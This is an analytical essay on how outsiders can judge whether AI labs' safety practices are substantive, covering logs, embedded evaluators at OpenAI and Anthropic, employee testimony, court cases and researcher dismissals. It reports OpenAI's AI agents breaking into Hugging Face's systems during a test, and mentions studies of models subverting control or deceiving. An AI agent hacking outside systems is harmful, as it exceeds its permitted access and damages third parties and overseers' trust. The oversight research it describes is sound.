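Szymanski and colleagues tried to limit this kind of bias through reflective memos and regular discussions among co-authors. The first author also avoided taking responsibility for the team's decisions. But all four authors were computer scientists, so they may have shared assumptions with the developers that an outsider would have questioned. The team at Eastern had an advantage because its members observed different groups and compared notes each week. A study of an AI lab could pair a machine learning specialist, who would notice a weak test, with a sociologist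 unfamiliar with such labs. Their views could still shift in the same direction if they spent every day with the same people.

Access may also put informants at risk. Gusterson later interviewed nuclear weapons scientists in Russia. He admitted in a commentary, summarised in UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*, that he had not thought through the risks to them or to himself beforehand. At an AI lab, a researcher's notes might record which employees criticised a launch. If the lab had a right to inspect the notes, those employees could suffer for speaking freely.

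### Chats, logs and AI agents

Much of the work at an AI lab happens out of an observer's sight. Szymanski and colleagues could follow informal negotiations because they had access to the team's Slack messages and email. Without that access, they might have watched meetings in which people confirmed what had already been agreed in writing. At an AI lab, two executives could set a launch date in a private chat while an observer sat in the release review.

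AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one, give an ethnographer even less to watch. If an agent runs a safety test overnight, there is no conversation to overhear, but there may be a detailed log of what the agent did. Souleles reports in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to Be Studied* that Gusterson himself suggested anthropologists who study powerful people may have to reconsider their commitment to participant observation. An ethnographer in an AI lab could read logs instead.

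Logs are good evidence of times and versions. They could show that a test finished after executives had approved the launch, or that someone repeated a test until the model passed. They are much poorer evidence of reasons. Diane Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's thinking because its engineers had to justify their decisions in writing, whereas someone who writes only "fine to ship" leaves no argument to examine. An AI agent may record a reason for each step, but that may not be why it took the step.

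The lab also decides which logs to keep and which ones a researcher may read. Staff who know that a researcher reads one channel can switch to another or talk by phone. A researcher who is also in the building might notice this. If a log shows that a tester stopped a run at midnight, the researcher can ask her why the next morning, while she still remembers.

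## What can outside evaluators working inside a lab establish?

Evaluators from organisations such as METR test AI models themselves, so they are better placed than an ethnographer to judge whether stopping a test early mattered. Since August 2026 some of them have worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where they can read internal data and question staff. What they can learn about a lab's safety practices depends on whether they are there to test its models or to examine its conduct, and on terms that the lab largely controls.

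### Testing a model and examining a company

To find out whether a safety practice is symbolic, an evaluator has to examine what people at the lab did with test results. How dangerous a model is doesn't establish how careful the lab is. For example, if an evaluator finds that a new model can break into a well-defended network, that doesn't show whether the lab already knew, whether its review board saw the same result, or whether anyone considered delaying the release.

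A model test can still give reason to question a lab's conduct. If a lab claims that its safeguards resist attack and an evaluator gets past them in an afternoon, the claim was wrong. The lab may have skipped its own test, which would be policy–practice decoupling, or run a test too weak to detect the danger, which would be means–ends decoupling. It may also have run a good test that happened to miss this attack. The evaluator needs the lab's records to tell which happened.

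*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its own frontier safety policy, while an adequacy review assesses whether the policy, and the way staff carry it out, is good enough to control the danger. A review board with no power should fail a compliance review, but a multiple-choice test of hacking would fail only an adequacy review.

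### Checking a lab against its own policy

Homewood and colleagues focus on voluntary compliance reviews, which Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had already promised to commission. They point out that people inside a company would learn from a review too, because directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know whether their colleagues follow the policy.

A reviewer could use four kinds of evidence. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, shows how it implements those intentions. Operational evidence, including staff interviews, shows how the procedures work in practice. Technical evidence comes from the company's models, code and monitoring systems. A board that never meets would still appear on an organisation chart, but internal reports should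 show that it has made no decisions. A reviewer would probably have to interview the people who set launch dates to learn that a board meets but has no power.

Homewood and colleagues outline increasingly ambitious approaches. In the minimalist approach, a large accounting firm examines only structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any actions if the firm finds a breach. In the comprehensive approach, the firm works with domain experts every year and uses all four kinds of evidence, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The minimalist approach would cost less, but a lab whose board never met could commission such a review and truthfully announce it. The review would then be symbolic too, much as Michael Power's account of auditing would suggest.

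Homewood and colleagues also list measurement difficulties among the obstacles. One source is vague commitments. If a policy says safeguards must be "sufficient", a reviewer has to decide what would count as a breach. The safety coordinators at Eastern University had the same trouble deciding whether chemicals were "stored appropriately". A reviewer can apply the policy's wording directly, turn it into a list of specific controls, or rate how mature the company's processes are. For a review board, the controls might require that members receive test results a week before they meet and that they keep minutes. The board with no power over the launch would pass on both counts, because the list doesn't cover that power. Whoever writes the list therefore has a large influence on the result.

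An outside review can also reach the wrong result, which may damage a company's reputation or create a false sense of security. Suppose a lab's board skipped its own review for 2 of 20 model releases, and an outside reviewer checks 5 of the 20 at random. The reviewer has a 55 per cent chance of missing both failures, and probably a higher chance if the lab chooses the five. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the lab never broke its rule. The reviewer may also mistake a paperwork error for a breach, if the board made its decision properly but somebody forgot to sign the form.

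Employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. But Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. Which happens presumably depends on whether management will find out who spoke.

### How far an auditor has to trust the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and how its own staff use models it has not released. An audit of a single model could miss, for example, that executives had given it to employees before the safety review.

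Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice in January 2026. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would take still less for granted at these levels, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

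Auditors need more access to provide higher levels of assurance. That access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Some of this is direct evidence of the company's conduct. For instance, records of computing power could show whether a safety team received the resources executives had promised it.

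If auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception, a clean report today means only that they found no problem in the evidence they had. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which signed agreements ten months later to assess OpenAI. These co-authors have an interest in the growth of auditing and a professional reason to believe that outside assessment works, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

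### Six days at OpenAI

METR investigated OpenAI in August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. The investigators had noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit.

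The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators.

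The investigation mainly concerned what the hacking agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated. The agents' transcripts are suitable evidence for that, but they are much less likely to show who at OpenAI approved the work, which warnings managers had received, or whether a safety review had considered that agents might escape. The investigation is therefore only limited evidence about whether OpenAI's safety practices were symbolic. The late delivery of the transcripts shows that the investigators could not rely on OpenAI's first selection of records, but a company searching a confusing mass of records might leave some out without meaning to conceal them.

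OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. After OpenAI commented on a draft, the investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, a pressure that would remain even if labs were denied editorial control.

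### Promises of employee-like access

In September the chief executives of both companies promised longer and deeper access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish important findings without editorial control. Sam Altman promised that assessors at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models, speak directly to employees and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators would examine the company's conduct, but Anthropic's first partner was to work mainly on models. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test the models, attack their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers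 intend. Anthropic said many details of embedded evaluation were still undecided.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, although the company said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to avoid a finding that would deter its clients from using a leading model.

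Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation.

Negotiations over these terms became public in October. Two anonymous people told Reuters that on 5 October both labs were still seeking strict editorial control. One of the two people thought Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential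 information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

The two sources may have wanted to pressure the labs, but Anthropic acknowledged in its reply a right to approve reports by new evaluators, which confirms part of their account. Reuters had also seen a contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

Labs have secrets to protect. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's data. AI labs and evaluators discussed preventing leaks by having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work. These employees could protect trade secrets, but they would also learn which colleagues had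 criticised the company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The lack of access to legal advice could matter for a study of conduct, because lawyers may discuss more frankly than anyone else whether a release would break a commitment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent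 chez Anthropic*.

In another project at Anthropic, METR was already studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes how METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

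METR's finding is about the pace of research, but it shows why having several kinds of evidence helped. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. A researcher who had only the polls could have greatly overestimated the speedup.

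METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals more directly with the company's conduct. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report it had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

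*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic expressed more doubt in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. In public, it had reported a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace. In private, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

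People who read only the public version could not have discovered this difference. It does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them, since its best estimate was indeed below two. It also does not show that a warning threshold failed to govern the company's decisions. To show that, METR would have to establish what Anthropic had promised to do on crossing the threshold, when its staff believed they had crossed it, and what they did next. METR published its judgement sixteen weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had newer models by then.

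Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

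METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not. Readers can therefore see how far the conclusions rest on undisclosed evidence, but they cannot judge whether another expert would have interpreted that evidence in the same way. This matters because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

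### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

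*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that none of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That seems right, judging by the tasks OpenAI has described. But Transluce's assessment could provide evidence of means–ends decoupling. Its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If the tests miss such behaviour, OpenAI could run all of them and still fail to notice a dangerous model.

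OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed in September. The accord includes independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should work, so a company could meet that part of it with a very narrow assessment.

The restrictions on talking to employees are a bigger obstacle to studying conduct. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that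 embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning has little reason to use a process that involves the company. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

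Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that executives chose a launch date before the safety results arrived, and OpenAI declines to confirm this. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said unless it finds independent evidence. A dated Slack message could provide that evidence, but Apollo has no access to Slack, which makes the rule more restrictive.

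### Choosing, paying and redacting

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In many cases, OpenAI can also approve individual members of the research teams, according to Mother Jones. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

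Anthropic's three-tier system shows how this pressure could continue after a lab has chosen an evaluator. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier, which only METR has reached, also have employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic may reasonably want to see first whether SecureBio protects sensitive information, but SecureBio also has a reason not to annoy the company it is reviewing.

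Payment creates a similar incentive. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between labs and auditors. They also want alternatives to companies paying for their own audits. Anthropic says its evaluators must not depend on it financially, so Faculty's independence will depend partly on how much of its income comes from Anthropic. The prospect of a takeover can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of a later offer could still make it reluctant to offend OpenAI.

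Redaction is harder to assess because a lab's motives can be mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This rule does not help much when the same fact is both a trade secret and the best evidence of a safety failure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding about conduct. Publishing that a review board never meets, for example, would not help anyone hack the lab, and a few weeks' notice would give the board time to hold a meeting.

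An evaluator's right to report what it could not see is valuable. For example, if Apollo announces that OpenAI refused it certain training records, readers can put less weight on its conclusions about training. But evaluators can report only the omissions they notice. METR and Redwood noticed gaps in OpenAI's data in August and then received more data, but a decision that executives reach by telephone may leave no gap in the data for evaluators to notice.

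OpenAI and Transluce also plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release models. This assessment would come closest to showing whether a review board has any power. How much it can show will depend largely on whether Transluce receives dated records of particular releases, including what happened when a test result put a launch in doubt, or only a general description of the process.

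## How far can the accounts of current and former staff be trusted?

Outsiders who want to know how a lab makes decisions depend on what its employees tell them, and on people who have resigned or been dismissed. Transluce, for example, may have to rely on employees' accounts to learn how OpenAI decides on releases. All of these people may gain or lose by what they say. Their accounts are still useful, because a motive affects some claims more than others. An employee with shares in a lab has a reason to praise its safety culture, but much less reason to invent the date of a meeting that a colleague could look up.

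### Staff who still work at the lab

Safety staff know which tests they ran, how much time they had and which findings they passed on, but often not why executives released a model. Their pay, shares and friendships at work give them reasons to keep criticism private, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can describe, so their public statements are likely to err in the company's favour or leave out the worst problems. In confidential interviews they may instead be too critical, because people whose job is to look for dangers may overestimate how much others neglect those dangers.

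Some current staff criticise their employer in public. While working at OpenAI, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. In September a researcher could have cited these posts, collected by thezvi, as evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed both men. The men and the company disagree about why.

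Warnings that staff gave before an accident are especially valuable. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing *The New York Times*, the members wrote that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

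If this account is accurate, it shows who raised the problem and what the executives put ahead of it, which is far more informative than an opinion about the company's culture. Hindsight could not have influenced the employees' warning, but it may have influenced which warning people later remembered and told a reporter. Staff at a large lab presumably raise many concerns that come to nothing, so a researcher would want to see all the warnings from those months and what executives did about each. The account also reached the public through a newspaper and then a political letter, so the original messages would be better evidence.

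### Executives

Executives know when they set a launch date, what they spent on safety and what they had heard before making a decision. They know less directly how staff carry out a test. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said at a conference in November that he had learned how serious the Hugging Face attack was from a security team member's message, so his account of his company's worst incident was partly second-hand. An AI executive who hears mostly from other managers could also be sincere but too optimistic, as the managers of BP's refineries may have been.

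Because of money, lawsuits and competition, executives are likely to overestimate how well safety practices work and to describe decisions as more deliberate than they were. Altman spoke at the conference two days after California sued OpenAI over the attack. He defended "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing models in stages because some dangers appear only in use. This is a serious argument for releasing a model early, but it does not explain why OpenAI failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

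Claims about resources are easier to check. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the same event that the company had moved 25 per cent of its production engineers to security work around August. Many employees would know if this was false, and an auditor could check it against staffing records. Confirming the claim would show that OpenAI changed what its engineers did, but not whether their work made another attack less likely.

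Executives are poor sources on other labs. The day before Anthropic was due to begin trading on the stock market, Altman was asked whether it was developing AI safely. He said that he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. His admission that he didn't know was probably the honest part of his answer, since he had no inside knowledge of Anthropic and competed with it for customers.

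### What a resignation shows

People who have resigned no longer need their manager's approval, so they can often say more than current staff. But those who speak out are unrepresentative, because satisfied employees tend to stay and many who leave say nothing. Someone who has given up a good job has a reason to believe leaving was right, and may remember old disputes as more clear-cut than they were. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, so a researcher who left in May may not know whether the review board got a veto in September.

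These pressures make former staff likely to be too critical, but contracts can discourage them from criticising. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these agreements. Before that, researchers could not have concluded from former employees' silence that they had no complaints.

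A resignation shows how strongly a person holds a belief, especially when leaving means giving up money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so money is an unlikely motive. But the strength of his belief does not show what he saw at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that METR's published account of OpenAI's agents alarmed Coxon days before he resigned. His decision therefore rested at least partly on a public document about another company, and is weak evidence about Anthropic's reviews.

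### Musk v. Altman

Witnesses in court can be prosecuted for lying, and the other side's lawyers can question them about their motives. Several current and former OpenAI insiders testified under these conditions in April and May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who owned a competitor, xAI, had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves.

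Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell as a witness. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks. She left after OpenAI told her in 2024 that it would dissolve the team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. She also worried that the directors who joined after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

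Campbell could see how her team's work changed. She could only infer whether the new directors supervised the company less well, because she did not sit on the board. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need a great deal of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. That is an opinion about what OpenAI should have been doing, and it doesn't show whether a safety review influenced a launch.

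Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until she resigned after Altman's return. In a recorded deposition, she said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that their concerns included lies and resistance to oversight. Her evidence mostly concerns Altman's general conduct, but it matters here because a board can't hold back a dangerous model if the people who run the company withhold or misreport the facts. Although she knew what he had told the board, she had also lost a very public dispute with him, which gave her reason to remember his conduct at its worst. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings. To decide between their accounts, a researcher would compare what he told the directors with the company's records from the same week.

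In the most specific allegation about a safety review, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without one and had falsely told others that it did not need one. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. Schizer answered that a non-profit board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had never worked at OpenAI and was giving an opinion about how boards should behave, so his answer is no evidence that Altman skipped the review. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reminded jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

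OpenAI's defence called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who joined its board in August 2024. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, a log of the trial, he said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. He testified that about 200 people there worked on safety and described safeguards such as monitoring how people use models after release. Unlike most directors, Kolter has the technical knowledge to recognise a weak test. But he depends on management for much of his information, and criticism of the company's safety work would also reflect on him. The number of safety staff is evidence that OpenAI does safety work, but not that their findings change launches.

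Kolter joined nine months after McCauley left, so both could be right about the board they knew. If so, a researcher should look for changes made during those months.

Cross-examination also revealed the witnesses' interests. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 when he objected that racing to build AGI was unsafe. Questioned by Musk's lawyer, Achiam said his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. The stake is a better reason to be careful with his opinion of OpenAI today than to doubt his story about Musk, since many colleagues were in the room when it happened. Musk agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI had the same problem. This admission is more believable than his accusations because it went against his own interest, but it doesn't describe either company's procedures.

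On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the decision rested on the statute of limitations, it did not determine whether OpenAI's safety practices were substantive or which witnesses had told the truth.

Lawyers ask about what helps their case, and Musk's case was about charity and money. California's new lawsuit deals more directly with safety practices. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for allegedly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth first. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claims, which OpenAI disputes. According to the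 complaint, OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes to trial, staff may have to say under oath who was watching the agents and what they reported, whereas an interviewer or an embedded evaluator cannot compel them to answer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation. Korbak and Balesni had also led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. Wang had promoted "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up.

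On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

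OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR they had done so more than once and that the conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces in full, refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' published letter. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but a spokeswoman said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It says it had supported the researchers' work and encouraged them to challenge ideas, and agrees with their recommendations on outside assessors and on keeping models' reasoning visible.

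The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation and that each heard a different reason. Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. Wang was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed this access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

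All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI or being The Information's source. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises the researchers' letter, in which they say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and in coordination with directors and senior executives. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company had put its near-term interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later said that part of him hoped the cause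 of the dismissals was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information was shared, who received it, when, or which rule each researcher broke. The company may have good legal reasons for saying little about former employees, and describing a leaked secret in detail could make the leak worse. The researchers are also bound by confidentiality, so they could not publish technical documents to prove that they had shared nothing important. The loss of the disappearing messages removed evidence that could have cleared or incriminated them.

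Dismissed employees have a grievance and a reputation to protect, so they are likely to overestimate how much their criticism contributed to their dismissal. A company accused of retaliation has at least as much reason to deny it. But the two accounts do not fully conflict, because OpenAI refers to clear policies and the researchers refer to working norms. Staff may have routinely used Signal and shared edited documents with outsiders while a written rule forbade both. In that case the information policy was itself decoupled from practice, and OpenAI could have enforced it against almost anyone.

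The best test of retaliation would therefore be whether other employees had used Signal with outsiders in the same way without criticising the company, and whether OpenAI dismissed them too. The House Democrats requested some of this information by 13 November, asking whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A fuller list would also include everyone OpenAI had dismissed for leaking, whatever their views on safety.

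Critics cite the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. Two disputed cases make retaliation more plausible, but they don't show how often it happens. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would often be among those accused of leaking even at a company that treated everyone alike.

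A researcher can rely on some of what the three say without deciding who was right about the dismissals. Korbak told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had worried internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI told the same reporters that its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Both sides thus confirm that the company was weighing access against secrecy.

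### Who will speak next?

The dismissals are likely to discourage other staff from speaking, whichever account is right. If OpenAI dismissed the three for criticising it, its employees have learned that criticism can get them dismissed. Even if the reason was a serious leak, OpenAI has not told the public what the leak was, so careful employees can't know that they are safe, and some will avoid conversations that the rules allow.

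Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is hearsay from someone with an interest in the dispute. OpenAI's current staff had not commented publicly when thezvi wrote about the case. Their silence could reflect fear, loyalty, legal advice or a belief that the company was right. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

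Even a moderate effect could change what researchers find. Suppose 100 employees at a lab know how its release review works, and 20 of them think it is powerless. If half of each group agrees to an interview, 10 of the 50 interviewees (20 per cent) will say the review is powerless. If a dismissal then frightens the critics so that only one in five of them will talk, while the others are as willing as before, the researcher will hear from 4 critics and 40 others. The figure will fall to 9 per cent, and the lab will appear to have improved even though its review is the same.

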